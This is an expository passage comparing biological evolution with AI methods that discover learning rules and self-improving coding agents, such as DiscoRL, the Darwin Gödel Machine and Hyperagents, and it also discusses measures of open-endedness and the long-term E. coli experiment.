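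1. Many agents play at once, each in its own environment. An agent outputs a policy, the probability of each possible action. It also outputs several predictions, including two sets of numbers to which the designers assigned no meaning.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, consisting of the agent's outputs, its rewards and whether the game ended. It reads this backward in time, so what happened later can affect its judgment of earlier moments.
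3. The meta-network outputs targets, which are the policy and predictions that the agent should have had.
4. The agent adjusts its own parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
5. After a number of such updates, the system measures how much reward the agent earns. It calculates the meta-gradient through those updates, averages it over the agents and adjusts the meta-network.
6. Each agent runs for a preset lifetime of 20 million to 200 million steps, and then a fresh one takes its place.

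At the end, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The meta-network produces targets for predictions without fixed meanings, so it can make the agents predict things that no researcher specified. Some predictions rose shortly before large rewards, and some carried information about how random the agent's future choices would be. The meta-network used these predictions to set later targets, much as hand-designed rules use estimates of future reward.

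The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any published hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. Learning the rule took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores.

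The Atari score is weak evidence of how the rule performs on new problems, because the rule was discovered on the same games. Its results on other games are stronger evidence. Without further changes, Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered on 103 environments, including ProcGen. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the comparison. It reached human-level performance in the survival game Crafter and came close to the best known result on the puzzle game Sokoban, neither of which was used to discover it.

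Other researchers have since tested the released rule. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small agents on six standard tasks and compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that became famous in 2015. Disco103 did worse on four of the six. This shows that a discovered rule can lose to an older one in conditions far from those in which it arose. The agents in this test had only 4 million steps and read a short list of numbers instead of images.

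In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) put Disco103 agents in teams with partners that were also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, the Disco103 agents averaged 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by a standard hand-designed method. In a navigation task with short training, however, the teams improved while the Disco103 agents became slightly worse. When Luo and Li paired the trained agents with their original, untrained partners, the teams scored below their starting level, so the improvement had come mostly from the partners.

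### The five tests give different verdicts

DiscoRL is not an evolutionary method, though its "population" of agents can make it look like one. The agents supply data about the rule, but none inherits parameters from another, and those that do badly last as long as those that do well. There is also only one meta-network, so there are no competing rules to select among, whereas AutoML-Zero's programs are copied and varied, and compete with one another.

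| Test | AutoML-Zero | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Do variants get copied? | Yes, by outside code | No, the outer loop adjusts one network |
| Do offspring inherit differences? | Yes | No, since there are no offspring |
| Does success change the number of descendants? | Yes | No |
| What defines success? | Accuracy on tasks that designers chose | Reward in games that designers chose |
| Can the way variation is produced evolve? | No, the types of mutation are fixed | No, the procedure for adjusting the network is fixed |

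The Price equation shows the same difference. A population of one rule has no variation, so the covariance between fitness and any trait is zero. All of DiscoRL's improvement therefore falls under the equation's transmission term, while AutoML-Zero relies on selection. DiscoRL achieved the more impressive result without selection, although it also had far more computing power and a much narrower problem.

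### Comparing ways to find a rule

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested several methods on the same components of reinforcement learning. In most of the comparisons, one contestant was a neural network trained with evolution strategies. Another was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which proposed code, saw how it performed and tried again. The results depended on what the rule had to take into account:

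| Component | Language model's proposals compared with the neural network |
|---|---|
| A penalty on large changes in policy (7 inputs) | Worse on the training tasks, better on new ones |
| A simple optimizer (8 inputs) | Better on both |
| An optimizer with 20 inputs | Much worse on both |
| The same optimizer with a memory of earlier steps | Better on new tasks |

The language model needed only tens of attempts, but it had to start from a good algorithm and often stayed close to it. Its best optimizer in the last comparison was very similar to Adam. This probably explains why its proposals worked on new tasks, since people had already tested Adam on a huge range of problems. The language model also benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment.

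Goldie and colleagues also trained new neural networks to imitate the learned rules. This took little extra effort and sometimes made the rules work better on new tasks. Translating the networks into short formulas rarely helped, and it failed when the rules had many inputs.

The study cannot settle whether evolution finds better learning rules than meta-gradients do. Goldie and colleagues left out direct evolution of programs because it would have required too many simulated training runs. They used meta-gradients only for Learned Policy Gradient, though they cite earlier work in which evolution strategies often found better rules than meta-gradients did. They ran each search only once. o3-mini is also far weaker than current models, which may not fail with 20 inputs as it did.

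Newer systems have combined language-model edits with selection. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved the code of three established reinforcement learning algorithms, first changing one of five components at a time and later allowing several to change together. The evolved programs beat their starting points in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm.

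Much of this improvement came from starting with weak algorithms. When Li and colleagues began with stronger open-source versions of one algorithm, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6%. Scores could also vary widely by chance. On one robot-arm task, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random numbers. Li and colleagues chose the best of five programs after running each three times, so some of the reported gains probably reflect lucky runs. Separate searches often produced the same ideas, such as error measures that are less sensitive to extreme values. They count this as convergent discovery, but the searches used the same language model, which may tend to suggest the same ideas.

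*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) applied code evolution to another kind of learned optimizer, in which a neural network adjusts a conventional search algorithm while it runs. The system has three levels: the search algorithm works on a problem, training improves the network that controls it, and coding agents rewrite the code for both. One agent edits the optimizer, and another edits the agents' instructions, including its own.

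Every version goes into a tree under its parent. Versions with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents, but any version that runs without errors has some chance. The score measures how much of the possible improvement an optimizer achieves. If a problem starts at a value of 100 and the lowest possible value is 0, an optimizer that reaches 20 scores 0.8. Yu and colleagues report that 100 rounds from a simple template produced a "performance leap" over the best human-designed systems of 121.7% on ordinary problems, 114.7% on problems with constraints and 104.3% on problems with several goals.

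Like AlphaEvolve, this system meets Lewontin's conditions. Its outer loop can also rewrite part of its source of variation, though the underlying language model and the scoring formula stay fixed.

### Is a learned rule a genome?

People often compare a learned rule to a genome and training to a lifetime. The comparison works well for AutoML-Zero and Lion. A program passes its code to its offspring, but not the parameters it learned during a test. Each offspring starts with an empty memory, much as Hinton and Nowlan's organisms start with their switches unset. Learning affects the next generation only through the program's score.

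In DiscoRL, the agents' parameters also disappear, but their training affects the rule much more directly than an organism's life affects the gene pool. Natural selection changes a gene pool only through which organisms have more offspring, whereas the meta-gradient gives the change to each parameter of the rule that would make the agents learn better. Hinton and Nowlan explained why nature cannot easily do something similar. To write a learned trait into its genes, an organism would have to work backward through development and learning to find which genetic changes would produce it, which is extremely difficult in a body. In DiscoRL, every step of learning is a known calculation, so the computer can work out the effects of small changes to the rule. This process is not Darwinian, but it is not Lamarckian either, because the agents' skills do not pass to their successors.

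A genome also specifies more than a learning rule. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes genes as setting the coarse structure of a nervous system, which experience then refines. DiscoRL's meta-network does not influence the structure of the agents it trains. Engineers decide each agent's size, what it observes and which actions it can take. AutoML-Zero is closer to biology in this respect, because its programs determine both how a model makes predictions and how it learns.

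In all of these systems, people choose the outer loop's tasks and define what counts as success. Gaspard tried to reduce this dependence by replacing human-designed games with randomly generated ones, but still chose the structure of those games and picked 16 that a conventional algorithm could already learn. The resulting rule beat an untrained rule on all 26 test games but trailed DQN on nearly all of them.

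A released rule also differs from a genome because it stops changing. Disco103's parameters stay the same however many agents it trains and however well they perform. To get a better rule, researchers have to set up another discovery run, with a new set of games and an outer loop they have written themselves.

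## Programs that rewrite their own means of improvement

A learned rule such as Disco103 cannot change the process used to discover it, whereas natural selection can change the mechanisms that produce variation. Several recent AI systems attempt something similar by letting a program edit the code it uses to make edits.

### Evolvability in biology

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, though definitions differ. *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology* quotes one by the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart that covers heritable variation in an organism's traits whether or not it is useful.

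The mutation rate affects evolvability. A mutation in a gene for copying or repairing DNA can raise the rate across the whole genome. According to *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*, a higher rate shortens the wait for a useful mutation but also adds harmful ones, and biologists disagree about the net effect on the speed of adaptation. Sexual reproduction also affects evolvability. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their lineages compete, and neither can get the other's mutation unless it happens again. With sexual reproduction, a single offspring can inherit both.

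Mutations may be random, but development makes some changes to the body much more common than others, as *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* points out. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, for example, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so they don't each need a separate mutation. Ordinary software doesn't adjust itself this way, so adding weight decay in AlphaEvolve's example took two matching edits in distant parts of a file.

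Biologists dispute how organisms came to be so evolvable, since selection cannot favor a trait because distant descendants might benefit from it. But selection can favor evolvability indirectly. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a useful mutation it caused, as long as offspring inherit the two together. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports experiments in which the environment switched back and forth between two states. When it switched about every 30 generations, evolution could favor genotypes that were not especially fit at the time but readily produced better-adapted mutants later. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) found in simulations that evolvability can increase even without competition, because more evolvable lineages spread into more unoccupied niches.

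A coding agent could rewrite its own means of improvement. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. The agent can edit this code, and a better scaffold may make it better at the next edit. The idea is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

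### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would need no such user, because it would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.
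2. One part of the program acts in the environment. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites of the program along with proofs about them.
3. When the searcher proves that making a certain rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the program makes the rewrite. This can replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

The rule is less short-sighted than it sounds, because "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step, except while installing a rewrite, when it earns nothing. One rewrite would take 100 steps to install, double the machine's points per step and delete the proof searcher. It would yield 900 × 2 = 1,800 points, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But suppose that with 50 more steps of searching the machine would find a rewrite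 that triples its points per step and takes equally long to install. Waiting for that one would yield 50 + 850 × 3 = 2,600 points. The first rewrite is then worse than leaving the code alone, so the machine cannot prove that it is better (if its axioms are sound) and keeps searching. Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

Those last conditions kept the design impractical. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory also has to ignore improvements whose proofs are too long to find. A modern coding agent held to this standard would have to ignore nearly every improvement. For example, a new tool for running tests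 might help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained, and nobody knows how to write axioms that would let the agent prove which will happen.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system makes a change, tests the result and keeps a record of it. It begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and then repeats five steps:

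1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

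The choice of parent favors agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become the next parent.

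Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions with a part missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Without self-improvement (the starting agent makes every edit) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
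| Always modifying the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Without the archive (always modifying the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the larger difference. Without it, one bad edit hampers every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, much as the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida included harmful mutations.

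Self-improvement mattered less, though its effect was still substantial. When the starting agent made every edit, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So more than half of the progress did not require agents to get better at editing themselves. A more direct sign that evolvability increased is that 51% of the full system's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

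The comparison has weaknesses. The versions had unequal resources, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run of either main reduced version cost about $10,000. The search also chose its best agent by scores on the same tasks that appear in the table. On the complete Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%, which is smaller than the gain in the table. The improvements were mostly practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose among them. Some carried over to other language models. The evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, but on Polyglot it raised two other models' scores by only about one point each.

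These scores are now out of date. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) reran the method with newer Claude models and reached 56.7% on SWE-bench and 68.3% on Polyglot. By August 2026, a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample before its scaffold had evolved. A stronger model might also change the comparisons between versions, but they are more lasting than the scores.

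### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that these two abilities do not match well. Their system decides which agent to modify next by adding up the successes and failures in each agent's clade, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants.

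Suppose agent A solves 8 of 10 tasks, but each of its three children solves only 3 of 10. Agent B solves 5 of 10, and each of its three children solves 7 of 10. A has the better score, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually modify B, because B's clade (B and its descendants) has solved 26 of 40 tasks and A's only 17. To avoid dismissing agents too early, the machine draws a random success rate for each agent and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws stay close to the clade's record if it has been tested many times and vary more if it has been tested only a few times.

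According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues also proved that a program with access to the true value of this measure could, under certain assumptions, imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the real system has to estimate it from those that do.

Selection in nature cannot favor evolvability this directly. By the time an animal's great-grandchildren succeed, the animal is dead and cannot have more offspring. An archive keeps every ancestor available as a parent, so the search can return to one whose descendants have done well.

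In both of these systems, each edit is based on one agent's record on one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the agents more to compare. A failed task might have required an agent to find the right file, understand the error, make the edit and check the result, and a single failure does not reveal which of these went wrong. Their system, which they named after Gregor Mendel's controlled crosses of pea plants, adds two kinds of comparison:

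- It can show an agent its own records on two tasks. If the agent failed both in a similar way, the shared weakness is more likely to be the cause than some peculiarity of one task.
- It can show an agent the record of an agent from another lineage on the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the two suggests what to change.

The second kind resembles crossover, but the system does not copy code between agents. The failing agent has to work out what the other agent did better and write its own version.

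Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the Qwen model, the same starting scaffold, 200 task evaluations and 24 rounds of modification. They then tested the scaffolds that had evolved on Polyglot on two other benchmarks, without further changes:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench sample | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
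| Polyglot sample | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The advantage on the SWE-bench sample is only three tasks out of 60. The advantage on Polyglot is larger, but an ablation gives some reason for caution. Without the comparisons between lineages, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9% with neither kind of comparison. Either comparing tasks helps only in combination with comparing lineages, or chance accounts for several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

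Weng and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, in which two parent agents pool the records of their attempts and past edits, and each uses the whole pool to modify itself. With about the same number of agents as the rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot. Both results suggest that horizontal inheritance is useful in code evolution. Unlike bacteria, which exchange genes without knowing what the genes do, a coding agent can study another agent's success and adopt only the part that seems relevant.

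### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent that makes an edit, but its designers wrote the procedure that decides what to edit, and no agent can change that procedure. The design also relies on self-improvement being a coding task. If the goal were to write better poems, an agent could become a better poet without becoming better at modifying its code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first version March, revised November) tries to remove both limitations. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent reads the code and past results and decides what to change. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The archive and the method of choosing parents are much the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

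On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the original had, although nobody had designed it specifically for coding. Zhang and colleagues then ran it on two other tasks together. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

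| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
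| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than versions with a part removed and than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the main benefit may be that nobody has to adapt the system by hand. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the jump to 0.710 came from fixing the format.

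A further experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They stopped the meta agent from changing and let it produce 50 new task agents. They then measured how much better the best of these was than the one it started with:

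| What moved to the new task | Improvement after 50 new agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original meta agent and task agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no improvement in a similar test. This is stronger evidence of evolvability than a rising score on one task, because almost all of the benefit came from the part that produces variation. The evolved meta agents had added code to track the scores of earlier versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry described generation 55 as the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and generation 64 as better balanced, and included a proposal to combine the two.

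The new task agents also started from 0.0 because of a formatting problem, so some of the improvement again came from fixing it. The benefit of transfer shrank with more time. When the whole program could change for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agent gave the search a head start, but it is unclear whether it improved the final result.

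Even in this system, much stayed fixed:

- The underlying language models did not change.
- People chose the tasks, which stayed the same throughout a run.
- People also designed the evaluation, and no agent could alter it.
- In the main experiments, a handwritten formula chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary results with a formula that the system could edit.

They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The evidence supports this caution. Self-acceleration would mean that each improvement to the meta agent makes the next one come faster, and neither the transfer test nor the 200-round comparison shows this.

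Other work from 2026 suggests that designing better agents remained hard for AI systems. In June, *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) reported that coding agents rarely matched human-built scaffolds when they had to build agents for mathematics, science and programming tasks, and that the few successes came mostly from proprietary frontier models. In October, *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) measured the quality of all the agents that Hyperagents produced in coding runs, not just the best one. In the median run, new agents solved an average of 17% of ten test tasks. Adding a learned model that predicted the effects of edits raised this to 29.5%, but having the system revise each draft once, without predictions, raised it to 29.25%. Combining the two raised it to 36.5%. The process that generates new agents therefore still had much room for improvement, and some of the gains were easy to get.

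### A limit on self-modification

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that even a program able to rewrite all of itself could not solve every problem. The result concerns computability, or what a program can work out in principle, with unlimited time and memory. The standard example of a problem no program can solve is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

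Suppose a computer can carry out every step of an agent's development, including every change to its code, using some outside resource such as a database or a teacher's answers. Lu proves that an ordinary program with the same resource could already solve any yes-or-no problem that the agent can solve for every input. In the proof, a program that never changes simulates the agent from the start, storing the agent's current code as data and updating it whenever the agent rewrites itself. If the agent ever became able to solve the halting problem, the unchanging program could solve it too, which contradicts Turing's proof. The result holds however many times the agent rewrites itself, and even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting.

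The theorem covers Gödel machines. It also covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, as long as the outside resource includes everything its language models and tests supply. New information from outside can let an agent solve more problems, but rewriting code does not create such information.

This limit doesn't determine how fast or how far AI can improve in practice. Lu's example is an agent that keeps adding answers to a table to look up later. The range of questions it answers quickly can grow forever, though a slower program could have answered them all from the start. Cutting a calculation from a million years to a second also stays within the limit. Every ordinary computer program has the same limit, including those that have already surpassed people at chess, so the limit is no reason to expect self-improvement to stop at any particular level.

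Lu's paper also proves that no general method can find a sufficient set of tests for every finite collection of programs, even when the collection contains only two. In a parity problem like those in Valiant's model, an agent might have to find a hidden subset of three chemicals. If it tests every case in which exactly two chemicals are present, the answers could fit both {1, 2} and {3}. Testing chemical 1 alone would then be enough to distinguish them, because the possible rules are simple and known in advance. In general, though, two programs might agree on the first billion inputs and differ on the next, or they might never differ, and no method can always tell which. A self-improving agent may therefore find a correct program but have no general way to establish that its tests were enough.

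## Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

A hyperagent can rewrite any part of its own code, but its tasks stay the same throughout a run. In nature, evolution also changes the tasks. Tall trees, for example, are a challenge for giraffes, and the trees evolved too. Open-endedness means continuing to produce new and increasingly complex things. Life has done this for billions of years, while artificial worlds such as Tierra tend to produce an early burst of novelty and then little more.

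Comparing the two requires a measure of open-endedness, and researchers do not agree on one. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) notes that some count any continuing novelty as open-ended, while others also require complexity to grow without limit.

### Two ways to measure open-endedness

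One approach from artificial life is based on the assumption that useful things tend to last. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) give each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species, a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If three genotypes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps, their counters add up to a total activity of 150, and their mean activity is 50. They also track diversity, which is the number of components, and how often new components last long enough to suggest that they are useful.

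A useless genotype can last through luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same times but to randomly chosen individuals. Only activity beyond the shadow's counts as adaptive. Systems then fall into three classes. The lowest class has no adaptive activity. In the middle class, useful components keep appearing but diversity stays within limits. In the top class, diversity keeps growing as well.

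Bedau and colleagues applied this test to Echo, a digital world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo never reached the top class, even when the researchers varied the mutation rate and two other settings over their whole workable range. The fossil record reached it in two data sets, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other covering 3,358 families of marine animals.

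Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start instead with an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

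It is learnable if seeing more always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because once the observer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, nothing later is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels remains surprising, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players. Its moves surprised experts, who could improve by studying them, but further training produced strategies that still beat the experts.

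The two definitions can conflict even for a very simple system. Suppose a lineage carries a number that a coin toss raises or lowers by 1 in each generation. The best prediction for any later generation is the current number, and the expected squared error equals the number of generations in between. At generation 100, the error is 4 for generation 104 and 9 for generation 109, so later generations are always harder to predict. By generation 103, the error for generation 104 has fallen to 1, so seeing more generations improves the prediction. The lineage therefore meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions. But no number is better than any other, so the lineage behaves like its neutral shadow and has no adaptive activity. Hughes and colleagues could reply that observers choose which features are worth predicting, and that few people would choose this one.

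Geb, a digital world whose agents have evolved neural networks, has the opposite problem. Channon reports in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* that Geb is the only self-contained artificial system that has shown unbounded activity under a stricter version of the neutral-shadow test. But after the early stages, people find it increasingly hard to see what its agents are doing. If studying earlier behavior does not help a human observer predict later behavior, Geb fails the 2024 definition.

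### The long-term *E. coli* experiment

A long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* tests whether evolution runs out of improvements when the environment stays the same. Richard Lenski, who also led the study of EQU in Avida, started it in 1988 with 12 populations of a single strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how researchers move 1% of each population to fresh growth medium every day. The bacteria multiply about 100-fold before the next transfer, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later grow evolved bacteria alongside their ancestor and measure how much faster the evolved ones multiply.

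*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* compares two curves for fitness over the first 50,000 generations. One is a hyperbola, which levels off below a ceiling, and the other is a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling. Both fit well, but the power law fit much better. When researchers fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later ones more accurately, according to *Endless Adaptations*, a page on the LTEE's website.

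Two invented curves show why forecasts matter. Both start at 1, the ancestor's fitness. After t generations, the power law gives (1 + t/200)^0.1 and the hyperbola gives 1 + 0.8t/(t + 5,000).

| Generations | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 20,000 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| 200,000 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 2,000,000 | 2.51 | 1.80 |

The curves stay close for 50,000 generations and then separate. Under the power law, fitness rises by 0.48 in the first 10,000 generations but by 0.04 between generations 40,000 and 50,000. Fitness still eventually exceeds any given level.

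*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces such a curve from two effects. First, a useful mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. One that would raise the ancestor's fitness by 10% might raise a well-adapted descendant's by only 2%. Second, lineages with different useful mutations compete, which eliminates many of those mutations. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* notes that yeast and other organisms also adapt more slowly as they become fitter. However, the shape of the curve does not establish its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that models in which mutations do not affect each other can produce a similar slowdown.

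Fitness can also rise without open-ended evolution. Bacteria can become fitter by growing faster on the same sugar, without doing anything new. One of the 12 populations did evolve a clearly new ability after about 31,000 generations, when it began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the medium from the start.

### Why artificial systems might stall

In *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), Miikkulainen and Forrest compare evolutionary algorithms with life in six respects:

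| Feature | In biology | In evolutionary computation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | Evident | Just beginning |
| New levels of organization | Transformative | Minor |
| Neutral change and drift | Essential | Minimal |
| Competing goals | Implicit in survival and reproduction | Written down by designers |
| Path from genes to organism | Complex and flexible | Simple and restricted |
| Coevolution | Everywhere | Tightly constrained |

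The comparison predates the use of language models to evolve code, and a list of differences cannot show which ones cause artificial evolution to stall. Other evidence helps answer that question for some of the differences.

The *E. coli* populations kept improving in constant conditions for tens of thousands of generations, so a fixed environment does not necessarily leave a population with nothing to improve. Changing the conditions is not enough to sustain novelty either. Channon describes experiments in which Stout and Spector tried to make simple systems pass the activity test, partly by changing the fitness function at regular intervals, but none of the systems reached the top class. In nature, evolution itself often changes the conditions, and earlier inventions become material for later ones. Miikkulainen and Forrest give the example of the citric acid cycle, a set of reactions that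 cells use to produce energy. Once it had evolved, many other chemical pathways could build on it.

The search space can also impose a limit, as it did in some of AlphaEvolve's problems. If a creature is described by 20 yes-or-no traits, only about a million creatures are possible. A larger space postpones the limit. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants to train on. Hughes and colleagues report that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Adding tasks and enlarging the agent's neural network both made its abilities more general, so the limit depended on the learner as well as its world.

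Most evolutionary algorithms also map code directly to behavior. Suppose a robot's code lists the length of each of its six legs separately. Making all the legs longer then takes six mutations. With an indirect description, in which one number controls all six lengths, it would take a single mutation, and the robot would be much less likely to develop a limp. Miikkulainen and Forrest argue that direct descriptions cannot scale to biological complexity. But they report that indirect ones often perform no better, so the evidence that direct descriptions limit novelty is mixed. Existing indirect methods may be too crude, since they leave out most of what happens as a body develops.

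Too little neutral change may be another cause. Up to 30% or 40% of random changes to software leave its tested behavior the same, so neutral variants are easy to produce. Evolutionary algorithms tend to lose these variants because they combine small populations with strong selection. If only the best five of 100 candidates can reproduce, a slightly worse candidate that is one step from a breakthrough will probably leave no offspring. Natural populations are often much larger and under weaker selection, so such variants can survive longer. The Avida lineage that reached EQU depended on such variants. Engineers use strong selection because it finds a decent answer quickly.

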